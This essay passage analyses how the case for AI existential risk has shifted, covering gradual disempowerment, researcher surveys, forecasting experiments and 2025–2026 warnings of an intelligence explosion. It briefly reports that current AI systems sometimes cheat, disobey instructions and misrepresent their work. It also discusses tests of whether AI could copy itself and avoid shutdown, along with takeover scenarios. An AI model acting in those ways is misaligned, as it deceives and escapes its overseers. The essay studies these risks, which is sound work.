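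The critic mainly asked why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose power, since there are few of them and they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to stop it. A co-author replied that each of them might knowingly accept a bargain that brings a century of wealth and power and then leaves everything to an AI, and that rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Another co-author suggested that leaders often choose bad advisers even when good ones are available.

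These answers show that a collective failure is possible, but not that it is likely among a small group with so much to lose. The critic guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands.

They also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit says his argument works if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He accepts that it fails if alignment means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The critic thinks AI that met even the first, weaker standard would greatly reduce the danger. Anyone who says "solving alignment" would not prevent disempowerment should therefore say which standard they mean. The claim is nearly trivial if AI can satisfy its developer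 while harming everyone else, but surprising if AI truly represents each person it works for.

### Whether "existential" still means the same thing

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of power shrinks, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. As an invented example, suppose people start with all of the world's income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After fifty years their income is about 2.7 times what it was but only 2.3% of the total, and many of them might think things were going well.

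In the older argument, the typical existential catastrophe was extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, also required an existential catastrophe to be a single decisive event, which would exclude both gradual routes by definition. Bostrom's wider definition covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. Carlsmith also thought that permanent disempowerment would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, even if people survived. Proponents of gradual disempowerment are therefore using an established meaning of the term, rather than loosening it to support their conclusion.

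But Bostrom's definition depends on what makes a future desirable. The critic thinks that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good for them. On that view, losing control is harmful only if the AI governs badly. The definition might also cover a permanent oligarchy, the critic's own alternative, since it could ruin the future as thoroughly as a civilisation that no human controls. That outcome would be grave either way, but whether it is existential depends on how much value such a world would lack.

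The argument is easiest to believe when its outcome is mildest. The critic tried to write the most convincing version he could, and it turned out better than he expected. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies compete, people come to accept AI systems that take more than 99% of what they produce for purposes of no value, and most people prefer AI that plays down the problem. The story is convincing partly because the people in it are not going to die, so they have little selfish reason to stop the process. He found it much harder to believe that they would let it kill them.

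Kulveit and colleagues need a further step to get from a shrinking share of wealth to extinction. They think AI-run activity could compete with people for land and energy until people could not afford to live. In the comments, a co-author granted that the owners of a vastly larger economy could keep humanity alive with a small part of their fortunes, but suggested that they might come to prefer using the resources for something else, such as machines they considered worthier than people. The critic replied that keeping everyone now living alive would be very cheap. Whether the owners would spend even that little depends on values that nobody has yet. An author who defends relative disempowerment against critics and then warns audiences about extinction would need to supply this step to avoid a motte-and-bailey.

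The "existential risk" label became more prominent when Kulveit and colleagues published a version at a machine-learning conference later in 2025. The original subtitle included the phrase "systemic existential risks", while the new title was *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The new version was a position paper, a format that encourages a bold thesis, and its abstract began with the same words as the original. Still, a reader who sees only the title will probably think of extinction.

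### How urgent the argument is

Neither paper gives a probability for the catastrophe it describes, and Kasirzadeh treats measuring accumulated risk as an unsolved problem. So nobody can check whether the confidence expressed in either paper is too high, and neither paper supports a figure like MIRI's 90%.

Their recommendations are also much milder than halting AI development. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to limit AI's influence and strengthen human institutions. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh would reserve centralised controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for decisive risks. She recommends that a network of regulators handle accumulating risks by watching different sectors and sharing data, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses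 in the banking system.

The critic would leave most of this work until later. He argues that people will understand a gradual problem better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. The token-tax proposal assumes instead that governments must start taxing AI before they stop needing their citizens. If people lose their leverage as human labour disappears, the critic's advice is safe only if they act while they still have some. They would then face a deadline even without a sudden event, though nobody can yet say when it would be.

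Better measurements would help test this argument. *Who's in Charge?* looks in ordinary conversations for signs that an AI has distorted someone's view of reality or led them to judgements that are not really their own. It distinguishes this from the structural exclusion that Kulveit and colleagues fear, so a rise in one would not establish the other. A more direct test would be whether governments respond less to voters as a smaller share of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. Proponents could publish forecasts of this before most of the change has happened.

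Some people hold the gradual argument alongside the older one. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, calls the problem a major one even in worlds that would have survived faster and more dramatic threats. Adding the two risks together is legitimate. Suppose someone lowers their estimate of the chance of an AI takeover from 40% to 20%, then decides that gradual disempowerment has a 25% chance of happening if there is no takeover. Gradual disempowerment adds 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, which brings the total back to 40%.

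The total hasn't changed, but half of it now refers to a process that would take years and might leave everyone alive. A halt could prevent both outcomes. But the argument that humanity must halt because it gets one try applies only to the 20% for a takeover. For the rest, a halt has to be weighed against taxes, limits on what AI may own, and whatever else people could try while they still had the power.

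## What surveys and forum texts show about the shift

Unlike the writers discussed so far, most people who worry about AI haven't published enough for readers to compare their arguments over time. Surveys and forum posts show roughly what larger groups believed, and one survey came close to answering Adamczewski's question about which arguments actually motivate people.

### How much of the risk depended on one fast-rising AI

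In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published a short version of the results. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

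- *Superintelligence:* a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- *Influence-seeking:* many AIs learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's "going out with a bang".
- *Easy-to-measure goals:* AIs pursue the wrong targets and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in his "whimper".
- *War:* developments in AI lead to a war that would otherwise not have been catastrophic.
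- *Misuse:* somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe.

The median answers for these five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. On average, respondents gave the superintelligence scenario about 16%. Someone with this average view who ruled that scenario out would reduce their estimate of the total risk by only about a sixth, so foom would not be an essential premise for them.

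Few respondents held the average view. A quarter gave the superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, including at least one who gave it 70% or more. Some of the "other" scenarios were variations on the five listed, and a war over AI might start because governments expect a sudden advantage. The one-sixth average is therefore a rough guide to how much depended on a jump.

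Almost all the scenarios in the survey, apart from superintelligence, had become prominent only in the four years or so before it, and they had received far less scrutiny. Respondents seemed aware of this. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair dice roll).

The most relevant result is that 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Newcomers with different arguments therefore can't account for the whole change. But respondents were relying on memory, and the scenario combines several claims, so they might have come to doubt the speed, the single AI or the hostile goals.

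Clarke and colleagues add that respondents may have come to think that other catastrophes were more likely to happen first. For example, suppose someone once put the total risk at 10%, with 8 percentage points from the superintelligence scenario. They later discover other dangers that add 10 points, without changing their estimate for that scenario. Their total is now 20%, and the scenario's share of it has fallen from 80% to 40%, although they are as worried about the scenario as before.

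A survey would need to ask respondents for their total risk estimates before and after the shift to distinguish this person from one who gave up foom, and Clarke and colleagues didn't ask for those. A separate survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, did ask about overall risk. A commenter there noted that the answers were well above Carlsmith's estimate, though his covered only one kind of scenario and ended in 2070. The answers suggest that concern remained high after many researchers had lost confidence in the classic story, but they don't show whether it had risen or fallen.

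Clarke and colleagues also defined catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built one. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Counting them would make the share that depends on foom look smaller without providing any evidence about foom.

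### Whether newer concerns replaced older ones

A group of researchers examined what people chose to write on LessWrong, rather than how they answered survey questions, in the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

Researchers collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment", read a small sample closely, and distinguished two ways of writing about risk. *Abstract* posts discuss future threats from AI itself, such as an intelligence explosion or a machine that turns the world into paperclips, and argue philosophically. *Tangible* posts discuss how people could misuse existing systems, and cite demonstrations. One such post reported that anyone with $200 and one graphics chip could remove the safety training from a large published model.

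The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each type and used a language model to measure which set each of 884 posts resembled more. The program's classifications matched the researchers' joint verdict for 85% of a 40-post test sample. By this measure, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% afterwards. A smaller shift in the same direction followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

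About 60% of posts were still closer to the abstract type, so the newer framing joined the older one but did not replace it. The number of abstract posts may even have grown. If the forum had published 300 relevant posts in the first year and 500 in the second, these percentages would mean that abstract posts rose from about 215 to about 300.

This does not measure whether people are abandoning the intelligence explosion, because a writer could drop the idea completely and remain in the same category. The tangible posts are mostly about terrorists and criminals using today's AI, whereas Christiano and Carlsmith argue that future AI systems could take power themselves. An essay on their arguments would probably count as abstract.

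The researchers also concluded that most authors write about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into camps. They found 94% of authors in both categories when they included every post, but just 2.3% when they included only the clearest examples. The higher figure is hard to believe because the data set had 454 authors and about 900 posts, so nearly everyone would have had to write exactly two posts, one of each type. The program probably assigned many mixed posts to a category more or less by chance.

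Even a reliable figure would not settle the motte-and-bailey charge, because authors are most likely to switch claims when they reply to critics. The researchers downloaded 12,768 comments but ran their classifier only on the posts. Someone could use the comments to check whether authors defend a different claim from the one they posted.

### Experts who had not heard the older argument

LessWrong users and AI safety researchers are a small minority of the people who work on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, mainly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people and roughly one in ten replied. Those with strong opinions may have been more willing to reply.

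Only 21% of the experts surveyed said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Instrumental convergence is one of the main premises of the Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument, so someone who never learned it can't have revised that argument or retreated from it. The debate over whether the case for AI risk has changed would therefore be about a case that many of these experts had never examined.

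Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a tool that people will be able to switch off, and others see it as an agent that may resist. The first group knew less about AI safety, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism. However, knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the causation may run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

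He also tested whether different arguments would change their minds. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a warning about several technologies by the programmer Bill Joy, a near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI misuse. None had a clear effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

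Some readers objected to extrapolation itself. One compared it to expecting human-level intelligence as soon as a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons. Another pointed out that a trend may plateau. Replacing the intelligence explosion with steady scaling does not win over these readers, because it removes a premise they may never have considered and relies on extrapolation, which they distrust.

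Survey answers about concern also don't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a proponent who quoted only the first figure would make the experts sound more alarmed than they were.

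### What eight weeks of argument changed

The best evidence about how individuals revise their estimates comes from a much smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The two sides read background material, debated online and on video calls, and had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

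| Probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public took the danger more seriously than they had expected, and one of the three cut their estimate from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. People should lower their estimates in response to such news if their fear depends on whether humanity will correct its mistakes, as it does in the scaling-based argument. But the lower estimates don't show that these participants had ever relied on the intelligence explosion argument or had stopped relying on it.

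Another participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe by moving some probability to a takeover that people survive. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as catastrophe, so someone whose fear shifted from sudden extinction to permanent disempowerment would seem to have become less worried.

#### The cruxes

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A reader of the report noticed that "avoiding shutdown" could mean anything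 from renting space with several cloud companies to the far harder task of breaking into secure data centres.

That crux is about whether AI could escape control, not how fast it would improve. The concerned group's other leading cruxes were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, though Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth.

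Speed mattered more over longer periods. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic therefore expected centuries to pass between AI matching people at most work and AI surpassing them in power. This is in effect a disagreement about takeoff, although it also involves how long people would choose, or manage, to stay in charge.

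The two sides also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. No single premise explained the gap, so the dispute would not have ended if proponents had dropped the intelligence explosion.

An earlier tournament compared many of the same superforecasters with experts. In 2022, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025, so both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by twice as many years. However, their errors about mathematics don't show how wrong they are about extinction.

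It is also not unusual for debates like this to leave people's views unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Averages and the people behind them

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which questions researchers who publish at major machine-learning conferences. The median respondent gave extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5% probability in 2022 and about 5% again in 2023. Other wordings produced somewhat higher numbers, and AI Impacts summarises the median as 5–10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

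Between the two surveys, respondents moved their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. A critic might take the unchanged median of 5% as a sign that researchers keep the same conclusion whatever happens, while a defender might say that they never based it on how fast AI would arrive. The median alone supports neither reading, because it could stay the same even if many people changed their minds in opposite directions.

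Suppose one person stops expecting an intelligence explosion and lowers their estimate of the risk from 35% to 15%, as in the worked example earlier. Another sees signs of deception in AI systems and raises theirs from 15% to 35%. Both have responded to what they learned, but their average stays at 25%.

Similarly, among the sceptics in the 2023 experiment, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a tenth person corrected a typing error. Their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, while their mean fell. Reporting only the median would suggest that almost nobody had reconsidered.

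A survey's average can also change without anyone changing their mind, if the mix of respondents changes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012–2014 found that people in philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields gave an existential catastrophe a probability of around 20%, compared with about 7% among technical researchers. At those estimates, a survey with equal numbers from each group would average 13.5%, and a later one with four-fifths technical researchers would average 9.6%.

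The same problem affects comparisons between the most worried groups. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That matches the concerned group's starting figure in 2023, but the people were different, and the 2026 definition also covered outcomes that humanity survives. The match therefore does not show that the field has kept its level of urgency.

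*Panel data*, which researchers collect by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly, would avoid these problems. To test for revision or retreat, researchers would have to ask each person how likely an intelligence explosion is, how likely catastrophe would be with one and without one, and when they expect very powerful AI. If someone's probability of an intelligence explosion fell but their overall probability of catastrophe did not, their other answers would show whether they now considered catastrophe more likely without an intelligence explosion, and the researchers could ask them why.

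Part of this already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set lists, for each anonymous participant in the 2023 experiment, the forecasts they made on the assumption that a particular crux came true. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how such forecasts fit together with a hypothetical participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%:

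0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Anyone who commits to such figures in advance can't later claim that both answers justify more alarm. But the experiment lasted only two months and had 22 participants, too few to represent a field.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a longer-running panel of experts, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. In one early result, the average expert appeared to give rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A commenter objected that this summary misreported the experts' answers. Such disputes matter more in a panel than in a single survey. If the organisers reword a confusing question halfway through, they can no longer tell whether the experts changed their minds or understood the question differently.

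A panel also has to begin before opinions change. Most of the people in the 2020 survey who lost confidence in the superintelligence scenario had done so before anyone asked them, so they can now only report what they remember believing.

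## The return of the intelligence explosion in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers in the 2020 survey had become less confident that a single AI would quickly take over the world. By 2026, scientists at the largest AI companies were publicly warning of an intelligence explosion. The return test depends on whether new evidence brought the idea back and whether the people now warning of an explosion are the same ones who had stopped relying on it.

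### Writers who never gave it up

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. Later that year their group, the AI Futures Project, replied to the sceptical computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The group called self-improvement "our key point of disagreement". It expected AI to enter a self-improving loop within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn the sceptics' calculations about its limits.

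The group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment when AI starts improving itself. It compared its growth curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. Bostrom's model of the intelligence explosion was also continuous but steep.

Kokotajlo withdrew his 2019 argument that a decisive advantage was possible without an intelligence explosion. He now says openly that he expects an intelligence explosion, so he is not using a modest claim to protect an ambitious one.

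Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, defended something closer to the original foom in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects somebody to discover a new kind of learning algorithm, more like the human brain's, and then go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence with little further work. He doesn't think today's language models lead to superintelligence, so their steady progress is little evidence for or against his view.

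In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that change could be extremely fast even without a software feedback loop, in which AI keeps improving AI without more hardware. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort would grow much faster.

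Their conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have ended the growth of training runs and that there is no feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold over a decade. By their model, a 1,000-fold increase would produce a century of technological progress in ten years, but they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because some experiments are slow and equipment is scarce. They give roughly even odds that a feedback loop would accelerate AI progress further.

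To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Institutions that learn by slow trial and error could not keep up, so an acceleration lasting years could leave too little time to correct mistakes, as the sudden jump did in the older argument.

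The tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment is a guess, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that fields such as mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine made no progress. That might be true, but such progress would produce fewer new weapons and political crises than the original century did.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slower change

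In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from people using it, and that people are slow to adopt new methods where mistakes can do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After such failures, institutions often keep using simple, decades-old statistical models.

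They also argue that AI can learn only so fast in the real world. A game-playing program can become superhuman in hours by practising against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through a feedback loop, in which better technology lets them drive in more places and collect more data. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go. Drug trials and economic policies face similar limits, since societies will not let AI experiment freely on people.

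Narayanan and Kapoor's third argument is that automating AI research might produce more papers without producing more new ideas. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could speed up research without limit, but they think its effects on the world would still be slow.

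The AI Futures Project answers that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. AI companies are even more eager, and little prevents them from using their newest models for research. As for driving, a teenager learns in a few months, so the two decades may only reflect how inefficiently AI has learned so far.

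This is a good answer about the research loop, which can run inside a company. It is less convincing about what happens next, because a superintelligence in a laboratory would still have to influence the outside world. The group suggests that the superintelligence could persuade bureaucracies to remove obstacles, but that assumes a level of ability Narayanan and Kapoor doubt AI will reach.

### The warnings from AI companies

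In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The phrase spread widely in June 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and say that "we are not there yet".

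Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they think is unlikely. AI might do most of the work of AI development while people choose its direction, which they think the evidence favors. Or AI might choose the direction too. They are least certain about how alignment would go in the last case, because small faults in today's models could become worse as each model builds the next.

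In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. If "starting to happen" means that AI helps people build better AI, his claim is true but fairly modest. If it means the full autonomy that Favaro and Clark described in June, the evidence does not yet support it. Readers who remember that definition could easily think he is claiming more than he can defend.

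Later that month, more than 20 researchers published a joint warning. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

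Chan and colleagues expect the main feedback loop to run through software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. They estimate that one developer could soon run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion *tokens*, or small pieces of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers, though they say this could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that models as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

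### Acceleration over years and the older jump

Economists have defined the term even more strictly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI capabilities would reach infinity in a finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the less extreme possibility that AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or computing power.

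| Source | What speeds up | How far or how fast | Must one AI pull far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | One AI's abilities | Far beyond everything around it within weeks or hours | Yes |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, conservative scenario | Technology in general | A century of progress in a decade | No |
| AI Futures Project | AI research inside companies | A continuous but very steep rise to superintelligence | No |
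| Chan and colleagues | AI progress through better software | Years of progress in months or less | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities | To infinity in a finite time | No |

"Intelligence explosion" can mean anything from a decade of very fast progress to a mathematical infinity. Alexander made the same complaint about "singularity" in 2014, and it applies here whenever someone uses evidence for a mild acceleration to suggest an extreme one.

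The newer accounts don't depend on one AI leaving all others behind, but some of them still imply the same dangers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives several reasons why AI-driven AI research might be extremely dangerous. Larger improvements between one model and the next would take away society's chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. A misaligned AI might corrupt all of its successors. A leading developer would also pull further ahead of a rival a few months behind. If AI research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

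Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states and companies could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also describe ways an explosion might be less dangerous. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Rivals might copy new methods quickly, and AI might speed up safety research as well.

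Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion would make existing risks worse and bring them closer. They don't present it as the only way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and they give no probability for one. But their urgency depends on an explosion. They warn that "the window for action may close" once it begins, a warning that would be much harder to justify if progress continued at its present pace.

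### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies now use AI for much of their own work. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this as the first stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see the AI systems as ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets or better programming languages.

Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude multiplied their output by about four. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower, and note that developers can overestimate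 how much AI helps them.

The agents also did well in an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal performance. A team of AI agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

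People still have an advantage in judging which experiments are worth doing. Favaro and Clark looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model judged that the best model in April 2026 chose better than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose well nine times out of ten, then by these figures the AI would have the better idea in about 24% of cases.

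As AI does more of the work, the parts it can't do start to limit the overall speed. Thorstad raised this bottleneck problem against the singularity hypothesis. Favaro and Clark accept that it applies to Anthropic, where human review of code now delays the rest of the work.

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% in March. This measure is more relevant to a feedback loop than lines of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Chan and colleagues also say that today's systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work, citing among other papers a 2026 study of AI agents' reliability by Kapoor, Narayanan and others.

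#### Trends outside the companies

METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Favaro and Clark give a recent doubling time of four months. Forecasts are very sensitive to such differences. In early 2026, a Claude model could manage 12-hour tasks. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,500 hours after 28 months, or roughly nine months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 190 hours, little more than one month of work.

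METR's current tests may not be able to settle this. METR could say only that one model released in 2026 reached at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Short, well-defined tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding whether a question is worth asking.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate has since stayed nearly constant, at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025 and about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

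A feedback loop strong enough to cause an explosion should eventually make this line bend upwards. The loop also can't explain why progress sped up in 2024, because AI was doing little AI research at the time. But AI's help may have prevented a slowdown, if new ideas were becoming harder to find. The index's scale is also partly a convention, so a constant number of points a year doesn't necessarily mean a constant gain in useful ability. The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in the title of a September 2026 essay where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

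### Whether the loop can sustain itself

I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of new discoveries in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find new algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if the two effects together are strong enough:

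(direct effect of better algorithms on discovery) + (effect on AI capability) × (effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8% more capable. If a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress gradually slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. If the same gain raises the rate by 1%, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

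Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from real data. Each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the figure has been about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. They add that the effect appears to be growing, so their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

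Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold, and think that newer systems are probably approaching it. They also calculate what might happen after AI has taken over all AI research. Their model describes software quality, *A*, which grows at the rate:

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much additional research effort helps, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *c* is a constant. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

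If the doublings kept getting shorter like this, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, close to the 18 months in Bostrom's version. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, because some problems require a sequence of steps and hardware can run only so fast. Still, the resemblance shows how much of the older growth model has survived, though its inputs now come from studies of AI research rather than from Moore's law.

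The evidence for those numbers is weak. With λ at 0.9 and β at 1.0, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and nine of them would take about four and a half years. Progress would still be very fast, but it would be slowing down. For two of the three areas of research, the plausible ranges include values that would make progress slow down. The estimates also come from a period when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the improvement attributed to software may have come from hardware.

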